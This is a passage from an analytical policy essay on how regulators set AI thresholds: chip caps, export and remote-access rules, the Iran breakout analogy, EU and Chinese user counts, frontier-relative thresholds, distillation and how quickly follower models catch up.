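The same schedule gets stricter when measured against the frontier. If leading training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a run that matches the leader's compute would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP after two years, and the company with its 2027 allocation would need about six months for it, up from 73 days. The company would be falling behind the leaders, even as it got much faster at building anything they had built before. The bureau gave two reasons for the rule, and the cap was getting tighter by one and looser by the other. It was getting tighter as a way to preserve the American lead, but looser as a way to keep models that could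 help somebody build a weapon away from people who might misuse them.

These times are lower bounds. The formula assumes that all the chips work together on one run, but a country's 50,000 chips would probably belong to many owners in many buildings. It also leaves out failed experiments and assumes that the chips' owner knows the best current methods. A follower who has to rediscover those methods may take much longer. Some followers can copy them, however, and distilling a leading model is a shortcut that the number of chips doesn't reflect.

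A government could instead choose a minimum time to reach a capability and use the formula to work out the cap on chips. Suppose it wanted anyone outside its supervision to need at least a year to reach a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cap would be about 8,000 H100s. As the compute required fell, the cap would have to drop to about 2,700 after a year and 900 after two, when it would apply to ordinary companies and some universities. A fixed training threshold presents the same dilemma, but a cap on installed chips is worse in one respect. A new training threshold can be limited to future models, whereas a lower cap would force owners to give up machines they had bought legally or accept supervision they hadn't expected.

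### Half of American sales

In January 2026 the Trump administration moved applications to sell some advanced chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). Each chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. The exporter must show, among other things, that no American customer would wait longer because of the sale and that the military wouldn't use the chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

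A cap on quantity also limits the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same chip that American customers have received since it first went on sale. The cap is a ratio of two cumulative flows, so it sets no absolute limit. If American customers had bought two million H200s, China could receive one million, about 20 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India. Running together at 40 per cent utilisation, those one million chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

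The cap rises as long as Americans keep buying the chip. When they switch to a newer model, the cap stops rising but never falls, and sales of the newer model don't add to it. A popular older chip therefore allows more exports than a new one does.

Whether half is too much depends again on the aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing doesn't exceed American capabilities or supply. A ratio of one half does roughly that for each chip, and the actual gap is larger because American companies also have newer chips that China cannot buy. But the gap in time may be short. If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with half as much as another is about nine months behind. The ratio also covers only these exports, not Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

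### A trigger for rented computing

For years, rented chips were the largest gap in the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that a company doesn't export anything when it lets a foreign customer use its computers remotely (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't import a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

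Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries also count. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to get a licence. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the figure and on how the rule adds sites together, so either could still change.

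Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a modern training cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. In nine months, about the longest that a training run makes economic sense, they could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would take about two and a half years before a customer just below the trigger could match, in a nine-month run, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. A low trigger therefore remains useful for longer as algorithms improve, but it also catches many customers who have no plans to train a large model.

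The trigger does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A company that rents 11 million TPP for three years can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering the rule. One that rents 24 million TPP for a week triggers it but performs only about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth as much. A limit on total FLOP per customer would be closer to what matters for training, but cloud companies would have to keep a running total for every customer and identify which customers are affiliated.

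A developer could also rent just under the limit from many separate companies. This would help with work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering users' questions or generating synthetic data, but not much with a single large training run, since joining the sites would presumably make them count as linked. In the 1990s, buyers assembled clusters from machines that were each below the limit at the time, and those clusters had the same strength and weakness.

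### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers used time to threshold as its measure. The negotiators wanted Iran to stay at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond. Before the deal, American officials put this "breakout time" at two to three months.

The Iran nuclear deal limited both the stock of material and the machines that could add to it. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, and could enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. For ten years it could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1.

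A rough calculation shows how the limits worked together. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units, and about 900 of those had already gone into the permitted stockpile. An IR-1 centrifuge does perhaps 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year to do the remaining 4,500.

time = (work required − work already done) ÷ (machines × output per machine) = (5,400 − 900) ÷ 4,500 = 1 year

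Neither limit would have been enough by itself. With four times as much low-enriched uranium, Iran would have had only about 1,800 units of work left, which the same centrifuges could have finished in about five months. Better centrifuges would also have shortened the time. Iran had already installed about 1,000 IR-2ms, a newer type that does about four times the work of an IR-1. With 5,060 IR-2ms, Iran would have needed three months instead of a year, with the number of machines unchanged.

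The negotiators had anticipated this, so the deal required Iran to put its newer centrifuges in storage and restricted research on better ones. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and by July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The time had shortened partly because Iran had better centrifuges and partly because it had accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which already requires nearly all the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

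Sastry and colleagues include an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium, and the two formulas have nearly the same form. Chips correspond to centrifuges. A better algorithm lowers the work required, while a better centrifuge raises the output per machine, but improving either by a given factor shortens the time by that factor. The AI formula above also needs a term for work already done, because a developer can start from an existing model. A developer who obtains a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and can usefully continue its training needs only another 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26.

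The comparison with the Iran deal is weakest on verification, which made the deal work. Inspectors could see whether Iran was installing a new type of centrifuge, which takes months. A better training method is software, and it can raise the output of every installed chip at once without anybody outside the company noticing. Nobody has proposed a workable cap on algorithms. Model weights are also much easier to copy than uranium is to move, so a limit on the stockpile would be hard to enforce for closed models and impossible for published ones. Physics roughly fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute a particular dangerous capability takes until somebody has built it.

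The need to know how many machines there are carries over. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would meet this need. They also discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would reduce how many chips can work together on one training run. Reaching a threshold would then take longer, even though no one would own fewer chips.

### Aguirre's double cap

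Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes hard limits on computation in the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would prohibit any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP or run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s until countries agreed to lift the prohibition. American developers would also have to register every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

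Aguirre counts training compute more strictly than California or the EU does. He includes every computation that could have affected the finished model, except trials that people looked at and discarded. For a distilled model, this includes the training of the larger model it learned from. If Nesov is right that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a larger one, the smaller model's total under Aguirre's method would be much higher than the figure Anthropic disclosed.

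The cap on speed covers the computing a model does when it answers, which training thresholds miss, so it also limits how many copies can work together. But the cap is generous. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so 10^20 FLOP/s would allow up to 500 million tokens a second. Even a tenth of that rate would be enough to run a million copies at 50 tokens a second each, much faster than a person types. If developers can fit the same capability into a model a third of the size, the cap allows three times as many copies.

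It is also not entirely clear what would count towards the cap. Aguirre defines the rate by the computation that went into a series of outputs, which suggests that a chatbot's separate conversations would count separately and that a million copies working on one project would count together. But he suggests using the total speed of the cluster running the model as an approximation. A popular chatbot could exceed the cap under the approximation while staying far below it under the definition.

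Neither cap limits how many chips a company may own. A developer with 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million H100s, could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so inspectors who visited every few months would arrive too late. Aguirre would build the control into the hardware instead. Chips in any cluster capable of more than 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s, close to the November rule's trigger) would regularly need permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. If the hardware worked as intended, the number of chips would matter much less, because somebody could stop a prohibited run before it finished. Companies would first have to update their existing chips, and Aguirre expects a robust version to require changes to later generations of hardware.

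He does allow for better algorithms. An international agency could lower the training cap to compensate, or raise it if developers could prove that their models were safe. The need to lower the cap is already clear, since on Nesov's estimate Anthropic trained Fable 5 with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the cap. If efficiency triples each year, the agency would have to reduce the cap to about 10^26 FLOP after two years to keep the permitted capability the same.

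Lowering the cap would cause a new problem, because the prohibition covers using a model as well as training it, and companies trained their older models with less efficient methods. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year would become illegal in the second, when the cap fell to 3.3 × 10^26, while a new and more capable model trained with 3 × 10^26 remained legal. The agency could exempt models already in use or convert each model's compute into effective compute at the date of training. The second option is fairer, but the agency would have to measure algorithmic efficiency every year, and developers with a lot of money at stake would dispute the result.

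## Counting users

Regulators who count users don't have to measure algorithmic efficiency, because the number of people using a chatbot doesn't depend on how much its developer spent to train it. The EU counts users to decide which online services get the strictest duties, and in August 2026 the Commission applied that test to an AI service for the first time. China uses much lower user thresholds for AI companions.

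### One tenth of Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. These services must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' mental health. According to the text from the Council of the EU, a service with this much reach may have a disproportionate impact on society.

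A user is anyone who sees or hears the service's content at least once in the month, with or without an account. Where possible, companies should count someone who uses both the app and the website as one user, but they don't have to track people to do this. They may leave out bots if they can do so without tracking. They must publish the six-month average of these monthly counts at least every six months.

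This allows more than one count for the same service. In the European Commission's list of designated services, updated in November 2026, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. The fashion retailer Zalando, also on the list, reports 74.5 million users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content.

The figure of 45 million is a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must reset it to a tenth whenever the population has changed by at least 5 per cent since 2020 or since the last adjustment. A 5 per cent rise would move the threshold only to about 47 million. Like a frontier-relative threshold, it follows another quantity, but the EU's population hardly changes.

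A service leaves the category after a full year below the threshold, and its duties end four months after the Commission notifies it of the decision to end its designation. The Commission designated Stripchat, an adult video site, in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025. Without the one-year wait, a service near the threshold could move in and out of the category every few months. Roblox, a gaming platform with 46.6 million users, would fall below the threshold if it lost about 3.5 per cent of them.

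### ChatGPT's search function

OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT's search function. The first three figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The fourth comes from Brandstätter (2026), *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

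| Figure | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Published 27 April 2026 | About 159 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In March 2025 the service was just under the threshold. If growth was smooth, the average passed 45 million around the middle of April, but OpenAI didn't publish its next figure until 22 October. The count for March alone was probably already above 45 million, since the average included earlier months, when fewer people used the service.

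The Commission then took another ten months, although it no longer needed better user numbers. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the quantitative case unambiguous and instead argued about whether a service that writes answers, rather than listing links, is legally a search engine. The Commission decided on 31 August that it is (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, more than 20 months after its average user count probably crossed the threshold.

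Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversational side. OpenAI's count of 185.6 million users also leaves out someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening but never sets off a web search, although the Act's concern with mental health seems to fit that person better than someone looking up train times. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only once supervision is under way.

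### Business users in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also includes user counts, but only to supplement its compute presumption. Annex XIII lists the criteria by which the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and two of them concern reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The other criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure. Neither count triggers duties by itself, because the Commission weighs them together with the other criteria.

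The AI Act counts users of a model, while the Digital Services Act counts users of a service. If three apps run on the same model and each has 30 million users in the EU, none reaches the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, but the model may reach up to 90 million people. The AI Act's criteria could capture this, provided the developer knows how many users its customers have. The number of business users is a rough guide at best, because the annex doesn't specify whether a bank that gives the model to 50,000 employees counts as one user or 50,000.

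### China's two counts

China published draft rules on AI companions in late December 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe them as significantly expanding Chinese AI regulation beyond its focus on online content to cover addiction and psychological harm. The draft required a safety assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

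The government issued the final rules on 10 April 2026 and kept both numbers. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They apply to AI that imitates a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. A provider that reaches either number must send the provincial internet regulator a report that covers, among other things, how many users it has, how old they are, how long they spend on the service and how it handles users in crisis. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

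The user counts are a second check, since a provider must also assess its service at launch, when it adds relevant features, and when new technology changes the service substantially. There is no further numerical trigger after 100,000 active users, even if the service grows to 100 million, but the regulator can still demand a new assessment, and it reviews the reports every year. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), defines neither count and sets no averaging period, so one busy month may be enough to trigger an assessment.

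The number of registered users can far exceed the number of active users, because registrations accumulate even as users leave. Imagine a companion app that signs up 40,000 people a month and loses half of its active users every month. Its active users level off just below 80,000, so it never reaches a threshold of 80,000 or more, but after 25 months it has 1 million registrations. If sign-ups then stopped, ten months later it would have about 80 active users and still 1 million registered ones.

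The second app loses only a tenth of its active users each month. It passes 100,000 active users in its third month, when it has 120,000 registrations. This app is the greater concern for a rule about emotional dependence, and it reaches the active-user threshold 22 months before the first app reaches the registration threshold. With thresholds of 1 million registrations and 100,000 active users, an app reaches the registration threshold first only if fewer than one in ten of its registered users are active.

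Registration counts still show a regulator how many people have tried a service, even briefly, and roughly how many people's details the company may hold. They are also easier to check than counts of active users, because an auditor doesn't have to decide what "active" means. But a company can lower the number by deleting dormant accounts, and otherwise the number never falls. The AI Act uses registered users in both of its user criteria, so businesses that abandoned a model years ago may still count towards its threshold of 10,000 business users.

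### What reach leaves out

The two changes that undermine compute thresholds do little to weaken reach as a proxy for risk. Better training methods don't lower reach, and a fast follower with 50 million users crosses the threshold just as the leader does. Cheaper AI may well push more services over 45 million users, because companies can afford to offer them free to more people, but those services do reach more people, and a revenue test would miss many of them.

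Reach is a suitable measure for harms that grow with exposure, such as misinformation or emotional dependence, but exposure also depends on how long people use a service. If 45 million people each use a search tool for five minutes a month, they spend 3.75 million hours on it. One million people who talk to a companion for two hours a day spend 60 million hours a month, 16 times as much, yet their service would fall below the EU's threshold. China's rules require companions to remind people about their usage every two hours, but don't use time as a trigger. The harm per hour may also rise as models become more persuasive, so total harm could grow even if the number of users doesn't.

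For other risks, reach is a poor proxy. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research has no users to report, and Latham & Watkins think internal use would probably fall outside China's rules as well. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't register with the developer. The developer may know the number of downloads, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. One person running a thousand AI agents still counts as one user.

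Misuse is the most serious risk that user counts leave out. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous even with 500 users if one of them wants to make one. A larger group of users is more likely to include someone with bad intentions, so reach is still relevant. But people with bad intentions can look for the model that suits them, and an obscure model with weak safeguards might attract more than its share of them.

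### A service that doubles every month

The EU's six-month average and six-month reporting interval can together cause a long delay. Suppose a new service has 1 million users in the EU in its first month and the number doubles every month.

| Months after the first | Users that month | Six-month average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.2 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 10.5 million |
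| 6 | 64 million | 21 million |
| 7 | 128 million | 42 million |
| 8 | 256 million | 84 million |

The monthly count passes 45 million after about five and a half months. A report at six months would give an average of 21 million, less than half the threshold. A report at seven months would still give an average below the threshold, although 128 million people would be using the service by then. The next report wouldn't be due until month 13, long after the service's growth would have reached the whole European population. Even if the Commission then designated the service immediately, the duties would begin four months later, around month 17, nearly a year after the monthly count passed 45 million.

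The Commission and national regulators can shorten the wait by asking for an updated figure at any time, and the Act names exponential growth as a reason to ask for more frequent reporting. In the example, monthly updates would reveal the crossing in month 8 instead of month 13, but no sooner, because the updated figure is still a six-month average. The average is meant to keep a service that is popular for one month from getting duties designed for services that stay very large.

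The EU already uses growth as a reason to count more often. A growth trigger with heavier consequences would need a floor, as would one on training compute, or it would mostly flag small launches. With a floor, it could be useful as a warning. For example, a rule covering services that have more than 5 million users and have at least doubled since their last published figure would have flagged ChatGPT's search function on the March 2025 figure, which was 3.7 times the previous one, about six months before OpenAI published a figure above 45 million. But the rule would not work for deciding which services keep the duties. It would not have flagged ChatGPT's search function on either of the 2026 figures, which rose by about 32 and 17 per cent, although the service was by then at three to four times the threshold.

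A regulator could also estimate how long each service would take to reach 45 million users at its current growth rate, and look more closely at any service within six months of that threshold. Among services that double every month, this would pick out those above about 700,000 users. But early growth rates are erratic. An app that went from 5 users to 50 in a month would, at that pace, pass 45 million within six months, so this rule also needs a minimum number of users.

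A low threshold on the number of users may catch fast-growing services early without anyone having to calculate a growth rate. A service that doubles every month passes China's threshold of 100,000 active users almost nine months before it reaches 45 million. But most services above 100,000 will probably never come near 45 million. This is a much bigger disadvantage if each of them must produce a safety assessment, as in China, than if they only have to report their user numbers every month.

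## Thresholds tied to the leading model, and followers that catch up

Regulators can keep a threshold from becoming outdated by defining the regulated group by its distance from the leading model, so that the threshold moves automatically. However, the rules then stop covering older capabilities. How much this matters depends on how fast followers catch up and on what defenders can do in the meantime.

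### Proposals for a moving definition

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued for a moving threshold in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026). Lawmakers meant the 10^26 FLOP threshold to cover a handful of systems, but Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would also miss capable models that developers derive from larger ones, for instance by distillation or pruning (removing the parts that contribute least). Maldonado wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

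Maldonado also wants the category to stay small, and the two aims are compatible only while few models have the dangerous capabilities. If 200 models could help somebody make a pathogen, a definition based on capability would have to cover all 200, and the category would no longer be small. Maldonado doesn't say which aim should take priority.

Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which would keep the covered group small. Its main attraction is a steady number of covered models, which Kumar and Manning forecast at 14 to 16 new ones a year. However, one large but inefficient run can raise the threshold for everybody else, and the developer that uses the most compute may not have the best model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month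 later, used 6.6 × 10^25, though both estimates are speculative. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 150 against 147. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would only just have covered GPT-5.

### An exemption tied to the best open model

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, used a follower as its reference point. Besides capping chips, it required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would exempt closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would bother to steal weaker weights when stronger ones were free. The 1995 study of supercomputer controls used similar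 logic to set its floor.

Unlike this explanation, which compares the models' capabilities, the legal text compares compute. It exempts a closed model if the developer used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks.

Grok 4 shows how much the two tests can differ. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 147.4 for Grok 4. Grok 4's weights would then have needed no licence under BIS's explanation, but would still have needed one under the legal text unless matching K2.6 took more than 5 × 10^26 operations. That is very unlikely, since Epoch AI estimates that K2.6's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148.

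The National Law Review described the exemption as letting the threshold float upwards with open models. The threshold could have risen only once matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations. If K2.5 is typical, open developers need far fewer operations than that, so the exemption would probably have had no effect so far.

If the threshold had risen, it could not have come down again, because BIS specified, to give exporters certainty, that better algorithms should not lower it. Suppose matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold rises to that figure. A year later, better published methods can match the same model with 10^26. A closed developer using those methods could then train with almost three times the compute needed to match that model and still be exempt, even though its own model would be stronger than any open one. Secret methods would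 widen this gap, and BIS itself observed that closed developers had proprietary advances that gave them more capability from the same compute.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers identified the best open model available and the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test was lenient, since an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright increases the lag to six months. The gap in scores averaged eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

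Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Follower and leader | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B matching GPT-4 | More than a year | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
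| DeepSeek-R1 following o1-preview | Four months, without fully matching it | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Three months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Four months on average, six on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
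| GLM-5.2 matching GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models on furniture-assembly photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Some of the differences come from how people measure the delay. Yaroslavvb measures it on the day an open model comes out. Epoch AI's daily average also includes the wait for the next open model, during which the delay grows by a day every day. If each open model arrived three months behind and a new one came out every two months, the daily average would be four months.

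The true delay is probably at the longer end. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single number because this hides which capabilities the models cover. That objection is serious for regulation, since an average over many benchmarks is a poor guide to when an open model will be able to help with a pathogen, and the cyber delay in the table is already longer than the general one.

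Followers also use surprisingly little compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about an eleventh of the compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability takes more than two years to fall elevenfold. The GPT-5 estimate could be far off, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Even so, K2.5 falls below the EU's 10^25 threshold, and it used about a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would not have covered K2.5 on the day of its release.

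### Distillation

Distillation is one way followers catch up using few resources. The follower collects a stronger model's answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the follower from having to discover how to solve the problems by trial and error.

DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One with 32 billion parameters then beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP:

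6 × (3.2 × 10^10 parameters) × (4 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 8 × 10^20

That is about a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for a later version of R1. (Training the small model in the first place took far more than this extra step.)

A follower can distil a model only if it can get the model's answers. Distillation therefore shortens the time followers take to catch up after a model's release, but it doesn't help them copy a model that its developer keeps for internal use. A leader can also hinder distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

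A compute threshold can account for distillation by adding the larger model's training operations to the smaller one's total. New York dropped its clause on distilled models in March 2026. The Diffusion Rule had a more detailed clause. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, suppose a model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished data from a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. Its total would have exceeded 3.2 × 10^26 operations, and it would have needed an export licence.

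But the developer could have avoided the licence by publishing the weights, since the rule didn't control open models, however they were made. The clause would therefore have restricted a company that sent a distilled model to one customer abroad, but not one that released the same model to everyone. BIS argued that, for now, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. That may have been right in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open model above 10^26 operations.

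### Efficiency helps the leader too

Better algorithms need not erase the leader's advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The *performance effect* is that everyone can train a better model on the same budget. The leader, who has the largest budget, can use the gain to reach capabilities that nobody had before.

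Suppose a follower always has a twentieth of the leader's compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples for both, each has three times as much effective compute, and the leader still has twenty times as much as the follower. But the follower can eventually do what the leader could do earlier. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year for both, as in the model used earlier, the follower is about 14 months behind (ln 20 ÷ ln 13.5). If efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold, the delay shrinks to under ten months, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

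This assumes that the leader and the follower have access to the same methods. Secrecy puts the leader further ahead than its compute alone would, and distillation brings the follower closer. The leader's advantage would also matter less if some capability had a ceiling that both could reach.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers will tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, so they should test for them and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for the same capabilities to become widely available later. A frontier-relative threshold supports early discovery well because it keeps regulators' attention on the developers most likely to find something new, but it doesn't help governments prepare for those capabilities to spread. The leader also won't always be first, since a small model trained on biological data might reach a particular dangerous skill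 before any general-purpose model does.

### A dangerous capability at 5 × 10^25 FLOP

In a hypothetical example, the largest training run now uses 10^27 FLOP, and a dangerous capability, such as expert help with making a pathogen, first appeared in a leading model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute used in leading runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the capability appeared two years ago. The table follows it from that point, assuming that efficiency triples each year and the threshold is one tenth of the leading model's compute. The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price and assume that computing performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year.

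| Years since first appearance | Leader's run (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | FLOP needed for the capability | Cost | Is a new model with it covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | $29 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | $14 million | Yes |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $6 million | No |
| 2 (now) | 10^27 | 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^24 | $1.4 million | No |
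| 3 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^24 | $0.3 million | No |

New models with the capability fall below the threshold after about ten and a half months, and the original model does so after about 18 months, even though it hasn't changed. Today a developer could reproduce the capability with about an eighteenth of the compute that triggers the rule. The regulator would still be monitoring roughly as many models as two years ago, but would have stopped monitoring this capability just as many more people became able to afford it.

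Setting the threshold at a hundredth of the leader's compute would double the period of coverage to 21 months, but that period would already have ended. In Kumar and Manning's model, each tenfold range of training compute contains about as many models as the range above it, so the lower threshold would also roughly double the number of regulated models. A fixed threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, where the relative one started, would have covered new models with the capability for a little over two years, but the number of models above it would have kept growing.

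Faster progress would leave regulators less time to examine each new capability, while new ones arrived more often. If efficiency rose ninefold a year, the line at one tenth would cover a new capability for only seven and a half months.

### Adaptation buffers

Supporters of a relative threshold can reply that society needs to watch a capability only until defences are ready. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide spread. She thinks trying to stop the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell, and that governments should instead use the buffer to prepare.

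How long the buffer lasts depends on how people get the capability. In the example above, the cost of training a model with the capability takes more than two years to fall below $1 million. But people don't have to train a model if they can download a comparable open one, which may arrive in four to seven months on the estimates above. The shorter period is the one to plan for, unless open developers deliberately keep the dangerous capability out of their models.

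The reply is strongest for hacking. A software company can use the leading model to find and fix flaws in its own products before weaker developers have a similar model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields like this, because AI speeds up both. Still, a fix protects only those who install it, and an old hospital system may go unpatched for years.

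It is much weaker for biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was extraordinarily fast but still longer than the estimated delay for open models. Governments can prepare in other ways, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. But that usually takes legislation, and even a change to California's compute threshold would take about a year to take effect after being recommended.

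A buffer is also useful only if defenders know that it has begun. If a company discovers a dangerous capability in an internal model and says nothing for three months, a seven-month buffer becomes a four-month one for everyone else. Close supervision of the leader would help here, which is an advantage of relative thresholds.

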